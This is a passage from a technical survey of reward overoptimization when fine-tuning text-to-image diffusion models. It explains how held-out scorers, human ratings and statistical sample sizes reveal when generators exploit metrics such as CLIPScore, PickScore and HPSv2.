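| PickScore | 0.2875 | 0.2870 |

Training on a different set of prompts preserved 83% of DRaFT-1's gain, but training on HPSv2 instead of PickScore preserved 23%. Only part of that 77% loss is error, because a generator trained on HPSv2 also learns real tastes of HPSv2's annotators that PickScore's users may not share.

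The remaining 23% was enough to put the PickScore-trained generator above SDXL, a newer and larger model that scored 0.2773. But PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same kind of CLIP model, so this result doesn't establish that the generator was better than SDXL.

In an appendix, Clark and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, training on HPSv2 and measuring PickScore, to compare three remedies for overoptimization. One of them relies on how DRaFT stores what it learns. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to them, a technique known as LoRA:

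$$W = W_0 + \alpha \, \Delta W$$

During training α is 1. Lowering it afterward moves the generator back toward the original, which it reaches at α = 0. The second remedy was early stopping. The third was a KL penalty, which they implemented by adding this term to the loss:

$$\beta \, \| \epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}} \|^2$$

where the two ε are the noise that the fine-tuned and original generators predict at the last denoising step.

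Scaling the added weights worked best, so training fully and then scaling back was better than stopping early, at least according to PickScore. Scaling is also convenient because a developer can try many values of α on one finished model, whereas each KL penalty strength needs its own training run.

Clark and colleagues also tried training a generator on CLIP similarity itself. The score went up, but after many steps the images for "a raccoon washing dishes" had visibly degraded. They judged this by eye and reported no second scorer for the run, so it illustrates overoptimization more than it tests for it. Another of their generators, trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic scorer, drew the raccoon faithfully almost every time, compared with less than half the time for the original generator.

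### A name for the test

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named the measure "cross-reward generalization" in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* and used it as their main evidence about overoptimization. Their reinforcement learning method, TDPO, trains a small network, the critic, to estimate a separate reward for each denoising step, and updates the generator step by step. DDPO, an earlier method, rewards the steps using only the finished image's score. A variant of TDPO, called TDPO-R, also resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs to counter its bias toward what it learned early in training.

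They tested three pairs of scorers:

| Training target (A) | Held-out scorer (B) | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | 45 animal names |
| HPSv2 | PickScore | 802 prompts from HPSv2's dataset |
| PickScore | HPSv2 | 45 animal names |

The Aesthetic Score comes from a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder. The network rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt.

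On all three pairs, TDPO and TDPO-R did better on the held-out scorer than DDPO and AlignProp, a method that uses the scorer's gradient much as DRaFT does. Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch instead of 2 and a lower learning rate. It then needed fewer images to raise the target score, but its held-out scores got worse. Evidently, a method can become more efficient at raising the target score while improving the held-out score less for each point gained on the target.

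The images help explain the scores. At an Aesthetic Score of about 7, AlignProp's images all had the same painted style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish".

For generators trained on the Aesthetic Score, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with twelve prompts not used in training: eight new animals, such as "lobster" and "jellyfish", and four short descriptions, such as "Four wolves in the park". TDPO and TDPO-R kept their lead, although twelve prompts is a very small sample. This test is stricter than changing only the prompts or only the evaluator, because neither memorizing the training prompts nor exploiting an error peculiar to the Aesthetic Score would help.

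Zhang and colleagues regard both a fall and a slow rise in B as typical signs of overoptimization. A fall deserves attention, but a slow rise is weak evidence, because B will rise more slowly than A if it measures something slightly different, even when every improvement is real.

### Which scorers to pair

PickScore and HPSv2 are similar enough that one may well miss the other's errors. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose a less similar pair to test SDPO, a reinforcement learning method for generators that need only a few denoising steps. They trained on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, and measured the Aesthetic Score, which does not. They describe the two as "potentially conflicting objectives", so narrowly overoptimizing one should not necessarily improve the other. SDPO raised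 both scores with 2, 4 and 8 denoising steps, and they concluded that it overoptimized very little.

Choosing dissimilar scorers is sensible, but training on ImageReward and evaluating with the Aesthetic Score is an easy test to pass. ImageReward learned from rankings in which attractive images tend to do well, so training on it could also raise the Aesthetic Score. And if the generator had drifted away from the prompts while still earning high ImageReward scores, the Aesthetic Score could not have detected it. The TDPO study used the reverse direction, which is harder to pass because a generator can raise its Aesthetic Score with images that don't match the prompt, and ImageReward may detect the mismatch.

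In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used HPSv2 as the held-out scorer, with the Aesthetic Score, PickScore or ImageReward as the training target. Their method trains a network to predict the finished image's score from an unfinished image. The method then uses that network's gradient throughout denoising, with a KL penalty at each step. They saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps and compared VARD with DRaFT-1, ReFL and a version of VARD without the KL penalty.

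The methods without a KL penalty often ended up with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially when the target was the Aesthetic Score. Dai and colleagues attribute the stronger effect with that target to the small set of animal prompts used and to the fact that the Aesthetic Score doesn't depend on the prompt. VARD with the penalty had the highest HPSv2 scores throughout.

The same paper reports a test on fresh prompts, with HPSv2 as both target and metric. VARD scored 0.3589 with the penalty and 0.3575 without it, almost no difference. The two tests used different targets, so the comparison between them is loose. Still, we would expect this result if the penalty mainly prevents the generator from exploiting the scorer, an effect that a test on fresh prompts can easily miss.

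These papers disagree about KL penalties. Clark and colleagues found their penalty less effective than scaling back the weight changes, and the TDPO study found its penalty less effective than resetting neurons, but the VARD results make the penalty look essential. The implementations also differ. For example, Clark and colleagues applied the penalty only at the last denoising step, while Dai and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, without LoRA, and did not try scaling back the weight changes. These results are not enough to rank the remedies in general.

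### Comparing methods at the same target score

VARD scored high on HPSv2 while reaching what Dai and colleagues call a modest reward, meaning that it did not optimize its target as far as it could have. Its advantage on HPSv2 is therefore harder to interpret, because a method can do well on a held-out evaluator simply by optimizing the target reward less.

Suppose that two methods follow exactly the same curve, with these invented values:

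| Aesthetic Score (A) | ImageReward (B) |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.90 |
| 6.0 | 0.95 |
| 6.5 | 0.85 |
| 7.0 | 0.60 |

After 1,000 training steps, the slow method has reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.0 and the fast one 7.0, and the slow method leads by 0.35 on ImageReward. Comparing them at the same Aesthetic Score correctly shows no difference, because a developer could get the same generator from the fast method by stopping it sooner.

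In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Aesthetic Score with seven methods and stopped each one when its score got close to 6.0. Their own method, SGPO, splits denoising into three stages and gives each a different reward. The table shows four of their held-out scorers, plus LPIPS, which they use to measure how varied the images are. Higher is better in every column.

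| Method | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 0.276 | 0.240 | 0.640 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 0.241 | 0.647 |
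| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.273 | 0.244 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

The methods have nearly the same Aesthetic Score, which is their target, but they differ widely on the held-out scorers, so reporting only the target score would hide the difference.

The choice of B matters almost as much. DenseReward shows a small improvement over the original generator on PickScore but a clear decline on ImageReward. TDPO's PickScore is practically unchanged, while its ImageReward, HPSv2 and CLIPScore are the lowest in the table. Its images are also the least varied, which no evaluator that scores images one at a time can detect.

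TDPO's poor result is surprising because it beat DDPO in its own paper on the same pair, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Here DDPO is well ahead, 0.897 to 0.676. The two studies used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and a rival team ran TDPO in the second. The ranking of methods in a cross-reward test may therefore depend heavily on the setup, which is a reason for some caution about results from a method's own paper.

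The same caution applies to SGPO. The matching is only approximate, since the Aesthetic Scores run from 5.959 to 6.072, and TDPO's gain over the original generator is 23% larger than SGPO's. If held-out scores fall as the target rises, the mismatch slightly favors SGPO. It can't be the whole explanation, because B2Diff also has a higher target score than SGPO and still does well on ImageReward. A simple improvement would be to interpolate between checkpoints and estimate each scorer's result at an Aesthetic Score of exactly 6.0.

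CLIPScore is also not properly held out for SGPO. During the middle stage, SGPO adds a bonus to the target score:

$$r = R(x_0) + \Delta E \, \|\hat{x}_t - \hat{x}_{t-1}\|^2$$

Here R is the Aesthetic Score of the finished image, $\hat{x}_t$ and $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ are the generator's predictions of the finished image at neighboring steps, and ΔE is the change in their similarity to the prompt. Yan and colleagues suggest measuring that similarity with CLIP. The bonus is positive when a step raises the similarity and negative when it lowers it. SGPO's CLIPScore of 0.244 is therefore weaker evidence than its ImageReward, which was not used in training.

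A comparison at one target score can also miss what happens beyond that score, so Yan and colleagues varied the stopping point. SGPO performed well until the Aesthetic Score reached about 7, then declined slightly but stayed ahead of the other methods.

### Search without training

Cross-reward tests work just as well when the generator stays fixed. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as a search for good starting noise. A deterministic sampler turns each noise into exactly one image, so choosing the noise determines the image. The simplest algorithm is best-of-n selection, which tries n random noises and keeps the image that scores highest under a scorer called a verifier. This can take a lot of compute, since trying 32 noises at 250 network runs per image requires 8,000 runs.

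According to *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025), the verifiers Ma and colleagues used included CLIPScore for how well an image matches its prompt, the Aesthetic Score for visual appeal, and ImageReward for both. Ma and colleagues found that selecting by the Aesthetic Score can lower CLIPScore, and vice versa.

It is tempting to call this overoptimization, but a fall in B under selection needs no exploit. Suppose that, among a generator's images for one prompt, A and B follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Selecting on A then changes B on average by

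$$\frac{\Delta B}{\sigma_B} = \rho \, \frac{\Delta A}{\sigma_A}$$

where the σ are standard deviations. The best of 32 images is about 2.1 standard deviations above average on A. With ρ = −0.1, B falls by about 0.2 standard deviations, and with ρ = 0.3 it rises by about 0.6. A slight tendency for the prettiest images to be less literal would be enough to produce a fall in CLIPScore, even if both scorers were perfectly accurate.

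Developers can measure ρ before optimizing by scoring a few hundred images from the original generator with both scorers. The formula then predicts how B should respond to selection. If B does much worse than predicted at large n, the highest-scoring images probably don't follow the pattern of the rest, so they are worth checking for exploits.

Search can also improve the starting noise itself. DOODL, which Clark and colleagues used as a baseline, does this by following the scorer's gradient. With 20 updates, it made generation about 60 times slower. Since it is not limited to a random sample of noises, it has more opportunity to find images that the scorer rates too highly. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) acknowledges that people could use images from its search method as adversarial examples against verifiers, and suggests training more robust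 verifiers on them.

### Overoptimization, trade-off or shared bias

The problem of interpretation is the same for fine-tuning. Suppose that B depends on how well an image matches the prompt, m, on how attractive it is, v, and on an error $e_B$:

$$\Delta B = b_m \Delta m + b_v \Delta v + \Delta e_B$$

Suppose a developer trains on CLIPScore and uses a preference score as B. B's weights on match and attractiveness, $b_m$ and $b_v$, are both 0.5, and its error doesn't change. In one case, training improves the match by 1 point and lowers attractiveness by 2, so B falls by 0.5. In another, training leaves the match unchanged and lowers attractiveness by 1, so B again falls by 0.5. CLIPScore rises in both cases, but the match improves only in the first, and in the second the whole rise is error. Since B falls by the same amount each time, the developer can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

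The developer could separate these cases with a scorer that measures only how well the image matches the prompt, such as a question-answering judge. If the scorer is accurate, its score would rise by 1 in the first case and stay flat in the second. Whether the first outcome is acceptable depends on what the images are for. Plainer pictures that show the right number of screws might be acceptable in a manual but not on a poster.

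A steady fall in B from the start suggests that the two scorers reward different qualities. A rise followed by a fall looks more like overoptimization, though a trade-off can also produce that shape if the generator first makes easy improvements that raise both scores and only later has to sacrifice one quality for the other. This makes Aesthetic Score runs especially hard to interpret. When ImageReward falls, the images may really have become prettier while matching the prompt less well, or the generator may have found a style that the Aesthetic Score overrates.

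A rise in B can also mislead if A and B share a bias. The DRaFT generator that drew the raccoon reliably also tended to produce richly detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Its training target combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score, and at least one of them must have rewarded detail too much. If PickScore and HPSv2 both reward detail too much, a developer who trained on one and tested on the other would see both scores rise, with no warning that the generator had stopped following such prompts.

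## Human ratings of fine-tuned and re-ranked images

When two automatic scorers disagree, or may share a bias, human raters can help decide which to trust. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used human raters at two stages in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. People first labeled thousands of ordinary images to test how well each scorer matched human judgment, and later compared generators that the team had fine-tuned on some of those scorers.

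### The TIA2 benchmark

The labeled images form a benchmark called TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), which has 550 prompts in three sets. The general set has 100 prompts from existing collections. The counting set combines 25 kinds of object with the numbers one to six, as in "three deer", and the composition set contains every pair of those objects, as in "a cat and a dog". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three annotators marked each image as a good or bad match for its prompt, and the majority vote decided its label. Only 42% of the images were labeled good.

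The main measure of agreement is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. TextNorm, in the last row, is the team's method.

| Scorer | General | Counting | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
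| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The CLIP model here is the one used in the original CLIPScore, and on counting it is not far above chance. PickScore does better, but its average falls from 0.87 for prompts with "two" to 0.59 for prompts with "six". For six chairs it is 0.18, so PickScore mostly ranked the bad matches above the good ones. Training a generator on PickScore would do little to teach it to count that high.

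### TextNorm

TextNorm compares an image's score for the true prompt with its scores for slightly altered prompts. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". Simple rules can produce the altered prompts, or a language model can write them. If r is the original scorer, y the image, $x_0$ the true prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the altered ones, the new score is

$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{\exp(r(x_0, y)/\tau)}{\exp(r(x_0, y)/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(r(x_j, y)/\tau)}$$

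where a smaller τ makes differences between prompts count for more.

One image in the paper has a CLIP cosine of 0.385 with its prompt, "a deer and an orange". Its cosines with four altered prompts are 0.314 ("a deer"), 0.368 ("a deer and two oranges"), 0.344 ("a deer-like orange") and 0.348 ("an orange-like deer"). With τ = 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the new score is 1/(1 + 0.001 + 0.183 + 0.017 + 0.025) = 0.82. The adversarial images of Freiberger and colleagues had a cosine of about 0.54 with every text in a list. An image with that same cosine for all five prompts here would score only 1/5 = 0.20, although its cosine with the correct prompt is much higher than 0.385.

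The altered prompts have to be close to the original. Applied to PickScore, TextNorm raised the average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780 with prompts from a language model, but lowered it to 0.641 with random prompts. Combining PickScore with ImageReward raised the average to 0.822, so most of the improvement came from using two scorers. Kim and colleagues also tuned the method's settings lightly on TIA2, so the results in the last row of the table are slightly inflated.

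### Fine-tuning on each scorer

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with DDPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model generated 100 images per prompt and then trained on the ten with the highest scores. Sample images show that training too hard on CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward or PickScore worsened both image quality and the match to the prompt. Typical faults were missing objects and wrong counts.

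The human study tested the benefits of TextNorm more than the harm from overoptimization. It used 30 prompts and 60 sets of four images, with three raters per set. The raters compared the generator tuned with TextNorm against the original and against versions tuned on ImageReward and PickScore. After supervised fine-tuning, the TextNorm version won about twice as often as it lost when raters judged how well images matched the prompt, and its image quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but its images looked somewhat worse.

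Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality suffered because TIA2's annotators had mainly judged how well images matched their prompts. The formula probably contributed too, because it cancels out anything that raises an image's score by the same amount for every prompt. This can include attractiveness as well as adversarial patterns.

Human raters in this study didn't rate the CLIP-tuned generator or compare the PickScore and ImageReward versions directly with the original. The results support using a scorer closer to human judgment as the training target, but they don't measure how far tuning on each of the other scorers moved the generator's images away from what people prefer.

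### Selecting images with VQAScore

Best-of-n selection allows a more complete comparison, because once people have rated every candidate, researchers can work out the result for any scorer. Li, Lin and colleagues did this in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, using 800 prompts from GenAI-Bench, a collection of 1,600 prompts from professional designers. DALL-E 3 and SDXL each generated nine images per prompt, and three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly").

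VQAScore, the team's preferred scorer, is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The model needs no training on human preferences. The table gives the average rating of a random image and the change from keeping the highest-scoring one instead.

| Scorer used to select | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SDXL, best of 3 | SDXL, best of 9 |
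|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random image) | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| HPSv2 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| PickScore | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| VQAScore | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.35 | +0.57 | +0.36 | +0.64 |

Using VQAScore to choose among nine images achieved about 40% of the largest possible gain in human ratings. The true share may be higher, because the largest possible gain was calculated by selecting images on their human ratings and reporting those same ratings, which favors images that raters scored too high by chance. VQAScore's advantage comes mostly from prompts that involve counting, comparison or logic. On those prompts, VQAScore raised DALL-E 3's rating by 0.30, while PickScore raised it by 0.05. On simpler prompts, both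 raised it by 0.09.

Using CLIPScore to choose from nine DALL-E 3 images instead of three turned a tiny gain in human ratings into a tiny loss, even though the chosen image's CLIPScore can only have gone up. The loss may be chance. The gain from perfect selection implies that ratings for one prompt vary by roughly 0.4 points, so the standard error over 800 prompts is about 0.014. But CLIPScore was clearly almost useless for choosing among these images. In the GLIDE study, re-ranking with CLIP had made the first DALL-E do much better with human judges. The difference is likely because DALL-E 3 usually draws the right objects, and CLIP hardly detects the kinds of mistakes it still makes.

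Li and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law applies to VQAScore too. VQAScore miscounts large groups and misses small details. Choosing among nine images is mild optimization, so the good results here don't show how reliable VQAScore would be as a training target.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scorers with human scores on 2,400 images in eight categories and found that no scorer was best in every category. VQAScore had the highest rank correlation with human scores for complex prompts (0.64, against 0.28 for CLIP) and for positions in the picture plane (0.53). ImageReward was best for shapes and textures, and other question-answering metrics were best for colors and numbers. CLIP was not best in any category. Question-answering scores also tended to cluster near 1, which makes good images hard to tell apart. A developer would do well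 to choose an evaluator that is good at judging whatever training is most likely to have damaged.

### Human votes after optimization in 2026

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared human votes with an automatic score for generators trained to write text in images. The training target was an OCR score, which measures how accurately software can read the requested words. Each of 21 people saw 20 sets of four images, one from the original FLUX.1 and three from trained versions, and picked the best on text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality. Flow-GRPO is an established reinforcement learning method, and GDRO is the team's alternative. The last column gives the match score from UnifiedReward, a learned scorer.

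| Generator | OCR score (target) | Best text | Best match | Best quality | UnifiedReward, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% | 3.26 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 3.28 |
| Flow-GRPO, shorter training | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 3.29 |
| Flow-GRPO, longer training | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 3.12 |
| Tie among the trained versions | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% | – |

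People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained versions, even though the score rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Flow-GRPO had made the letters huge and upright, which suits the software but leaves less room for the rest of the picture.

UnifiedReward detected the damage at 0.95 but gave the shorter Flow-GRPO run the highest match score, although people chose that run less often than the original. Some of this gap may come from vote-splitting, since the two Flow-GRPO versions together got 26.4% on match, about as much as the original alone. Vote-splitting does not explain the difference between GDRO and the shorter run, at the same OCR score, as easily.

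Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested their generators on Arena, a public site where users vote between two images without knowing which models made them. The training reward combined a preference score with checklist questions about the prompt and, in the later stages, withheld credit from images with known exploits. Training raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating from 1,133 ± 14 to 1,202 ± 13, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 60% over the original model.

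The automatic judges gave roughly similar results. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the final versions win rates of 63% or 66%, depending on which preference score the team had trained on, and GPT-5.4 gave 62% or 57%. Gemini's figures are probably a little high because the team had also used Gemini to pick the best checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts.

The less successful runs have only automatic evaluations. Training on a preference score alone gave win rates of 51% and 46% with Gemini as the evaluator, and the images followed the prompts less faithfully as training continued. A run that optimized PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore together, with extra rewards in two of its five stages, won only 29% of comparisons with the original when Gemini was the evaluator and 40% when GPT-5.4 was.

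### Wording, care and overlooked defects

Human ratings depend heavily on how researchers collect them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi et al., 2023) surveys 37 papers, of which only 20 used human raters. Four of those 20 gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

The team then tried two versions of a questionnaire on the same 200 images, half of them real photographs. They measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With generic labels on a five-point scale, alpha was 0.07 for match and 0.18 for realism. More specific questions and labels raised it to 0.26 and 0.39. Annotators in the GenAI-Bench study, who used the protocol Otani and colleagues recommend, reached 0.72.

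Careless raters can hide the damage that a test is meant to find. Lightly screened workers gave Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5 for realism and photographs 4.78. Workers with a proven record gave the generated images 2.65 and the photographs 4.58, a gap about twice as large.

Careful raters also miss some defects. A person who sees one image per prompt can't notice that a generator now draws the same face every time, and showing several images together, as in the TIA2 study, helps only partly. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that the training target also affects how easily people notice damage. An OCR score measures only the text in an image, so the damage from training on it is easy to see. Training on PickScore can also move a generator outside its original range of images, but this is hard to notice because the images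 still look good.

### How many comparisons are enough

If the true win rate is p and a study makes n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 comparisons and an observed win rate of 58%, the margin of error is 5.6 points. The plausible range is therefore 52.4% to 63.6%, so the gain is probably real. An observed rate of 54% would not be enough to tell whether there was a gain.

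A developer who is planning a study should also allow for bad luck. To have an 80% chance of a clear result, the number of comparisons needs to be about $(1.4/(p - 0.5))^2$:

| True win rate | Elo difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 50 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 |
| 55% | 35 | 800 |
| 52.5% | 17 | 3,100 |

A few hundred comparisons would therefore be enough to confirm a gain like FLUX.2-dev's. Ban and colleagues also report a gain of 19.5 points for a second generator, Ideogram 4. This corresponds to a win rate of 52.8%, which would take about 2,500 direct comparisons to confirm.

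These numbers assume independent comparisons, but votes on the same images are not independent. If m people judge each set and their answers have a correlation of ρ, n votes count as only $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. The GDRO study collected 420 votes per question on only 20 sets of images. Assuming ρ = 0.3, those votes would count as about 60. The TIA2 study's 180 votes on 60 sets would count as about 110, or slightly fewer because each prompt supplied two sets. For a fixed budget, adding prompts is usually better than adding votes on the same images.

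## Held-out scores in reinforcement learning of image generators

Flow-GRPO, the method that produced huge upright letters in the GDRO study, belongs to a family of reinforcement learning methods that spread quickly through image generation in 2025. Papers on these methods usually report six or more scores, and readers often have to work out which ones were training targets.

### How GRPO works

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) began as a method for language models. It compares each image with the others generated from the same prompt. If image i gets the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

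$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits the size of each update, and many versions add a KL penalty. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes essentially this procedure for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and include Stable Diffusion 3.5.

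GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so small differences in CLIPScore can produce the same advantages as large ones. Four images with cosines of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four images with cosines of 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301. Once all the images in a group match the prompt about equally well, the remaining differences may be mostly scorer error, but GRPO still weights them as heavily as larger differences.

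### Training targets and held-out scores in four papers

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to flow models. These models normally add no randomness after the initial noise, so *Flow-GRPO* adds noise at each step, which makes the images in a group more varied and the probability of each step easy to compute. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not need those probabilities. It trains on finished images, pulling the generator toward high-scoring ones and away from low-scoring ones.

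*AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to LlamaGen, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADRPO, which, like GRPO, compares each image's score with the average for its prompt, but varies the penalty for diverging from the original generator.

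| Method | Training target | Target scores reported as results | Held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRPO | CLIPScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic Score, BLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore |
| AR-GRPO | CLIP similarity, HPSv2, MANIQA (image quality) and a realism judge, added together | CLIPScore, HPSv2 | Aesthetic Score, DeQA (image quality), ImageReward, PickScore, UnifiedReward, GenEval |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval, text accuracy or PickScore, in separate runs | The same three | Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward, UnifiedReward |
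| DiffusionNFT | One reward, such as GenEval, or several together | "In-domain" rewards | "Out-of-domain" rewards |

All four papers include held-out scores, but some separate these from the target scores more clearly than others. Liu and colleagues state that they added their four quality scores to detect reward hacking, and compute them on DrawBench, a general set of test prompts. Zheng and colleagues label their scores "in-domain" and "out-of-domain". Yuan and colleagues group their scores by what they measure, so CLIPScore and HPSv2 appear under "alignment" beside scores that were not used in training.

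### CLIPScore as the only reward

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with CLIPScore as the reward and compared ADRPO with three other methods. RAFT trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images, DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences, and ORW-CFM-W2 weights images by reward and applies a fixed penalty. BLIPScore measures text–image match with BLIP instead of CLIP.

| Version | CLIPScore | Variety (CLIP) | Aesthetic Score | BLIPScore | ImageReward | PickScore |
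|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.501 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.512 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 0.509 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 0.542 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 0.567 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

ADRPO raised all four held-out scores along with CLIPScore, its training target. Two of the four, BLIPScore and ImageReward, are based on BLIP, so their rise is fairly good evidence that the gain wasn't only a quirk of CLIP. CLIPScore alone would have missed the decline under RAFT, which left CLIPScore practically the same as the original generator's but lowered ImageReward from 0.97 to 0.22 and made the images much less varied.

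The variety column is the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of different images. Fan and colleagues' main evidence that ADRPO avoids reward hacking is a plot of CLIPScore against this measure, so both axes depend on CLIP. The measure detected the loss of variety under RAFT and ORW-CFM-W2. But Ganz and Elad showed that invisible changes to an image can shift its CLIP embedding a long way, so a measure of variety from another model would be safer.

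ADRPO is also worth watching closely on longer runs because its penalty has strength $\beta_0 - A$, which falls as the image's advantage A rises. In these experiments $\beta_0$ was 1 and A could range from −1 to 1, so the penalty strength ranged from 2 for the worst images to 0 for the best. An image that CLIP badly overrates therefore gets little or no penalty. The held-out scores suggest that this did no visible harm here, but a stronger optimizer might find more such images.

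Fan and colleagues also conclude that their 2-billion-parameter generator beats the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev at tasks such as attribute binding and compositional control. Its lead on CLIPScore (32.97 to 31.72) is weak evidence for this, because they trained their own generator on that score but not FLUX.1-dev. The leads on ImageReward and PickScore are more convincing, but neither score measures object positions well, so the comparison would have needed a score like GenEval.

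### CLIPScore can rise without being a target

Yuan and colleagues retrained LlamaGen with each kind of reward left out in turn. They measured CLIPScore and ImageReward on DrawBench, and GenEval on its own prompts:

| Rewards used in training | CLIPScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.245 | −1.784 | 0.306 |
| All | 0.274 | −0.712 | 0.324 |
| All except CLIP and HPSv2 | 0.272 | −0.805 | 0.225 |
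| All except MANIQA | 0.274 | −0.726 | 0.254 |
| All except the realism judge | 0.274 | −0.683 | 0.260 |

The surprising result is in the third row, where CLIPScore was held out but still made 93% of the gain it made with all the rewards. In the same run, GenEval fell by about a quarter, and the generator drew the right number of objects half as often (9.7% of the time, down from 19.7%). A developer who checked this run with CLIPScore would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the images followed the prompts, even though CLIPScore was held out.

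A likely explanation is that the original generator's images were poor, and CLIP gives cleaner images higher scores even when some objects are missing. The realism judge may also have contributed, because it receives the prompt along with the image. CLIPScore and GenEval use different prompts, so the comparison is not exact, but the four trained versions differ by at most 0.002 on CLIPScore and by up to 0.099 on GenEval.

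The reward kept rising throughout training, but Yuan and colleagues saw the generator get worse in the later stages, so they evaluated the text-to-image version at step 300. That choice was sensible, but the published scores therefore measure the generator before most of its decline.

### The checks in Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT

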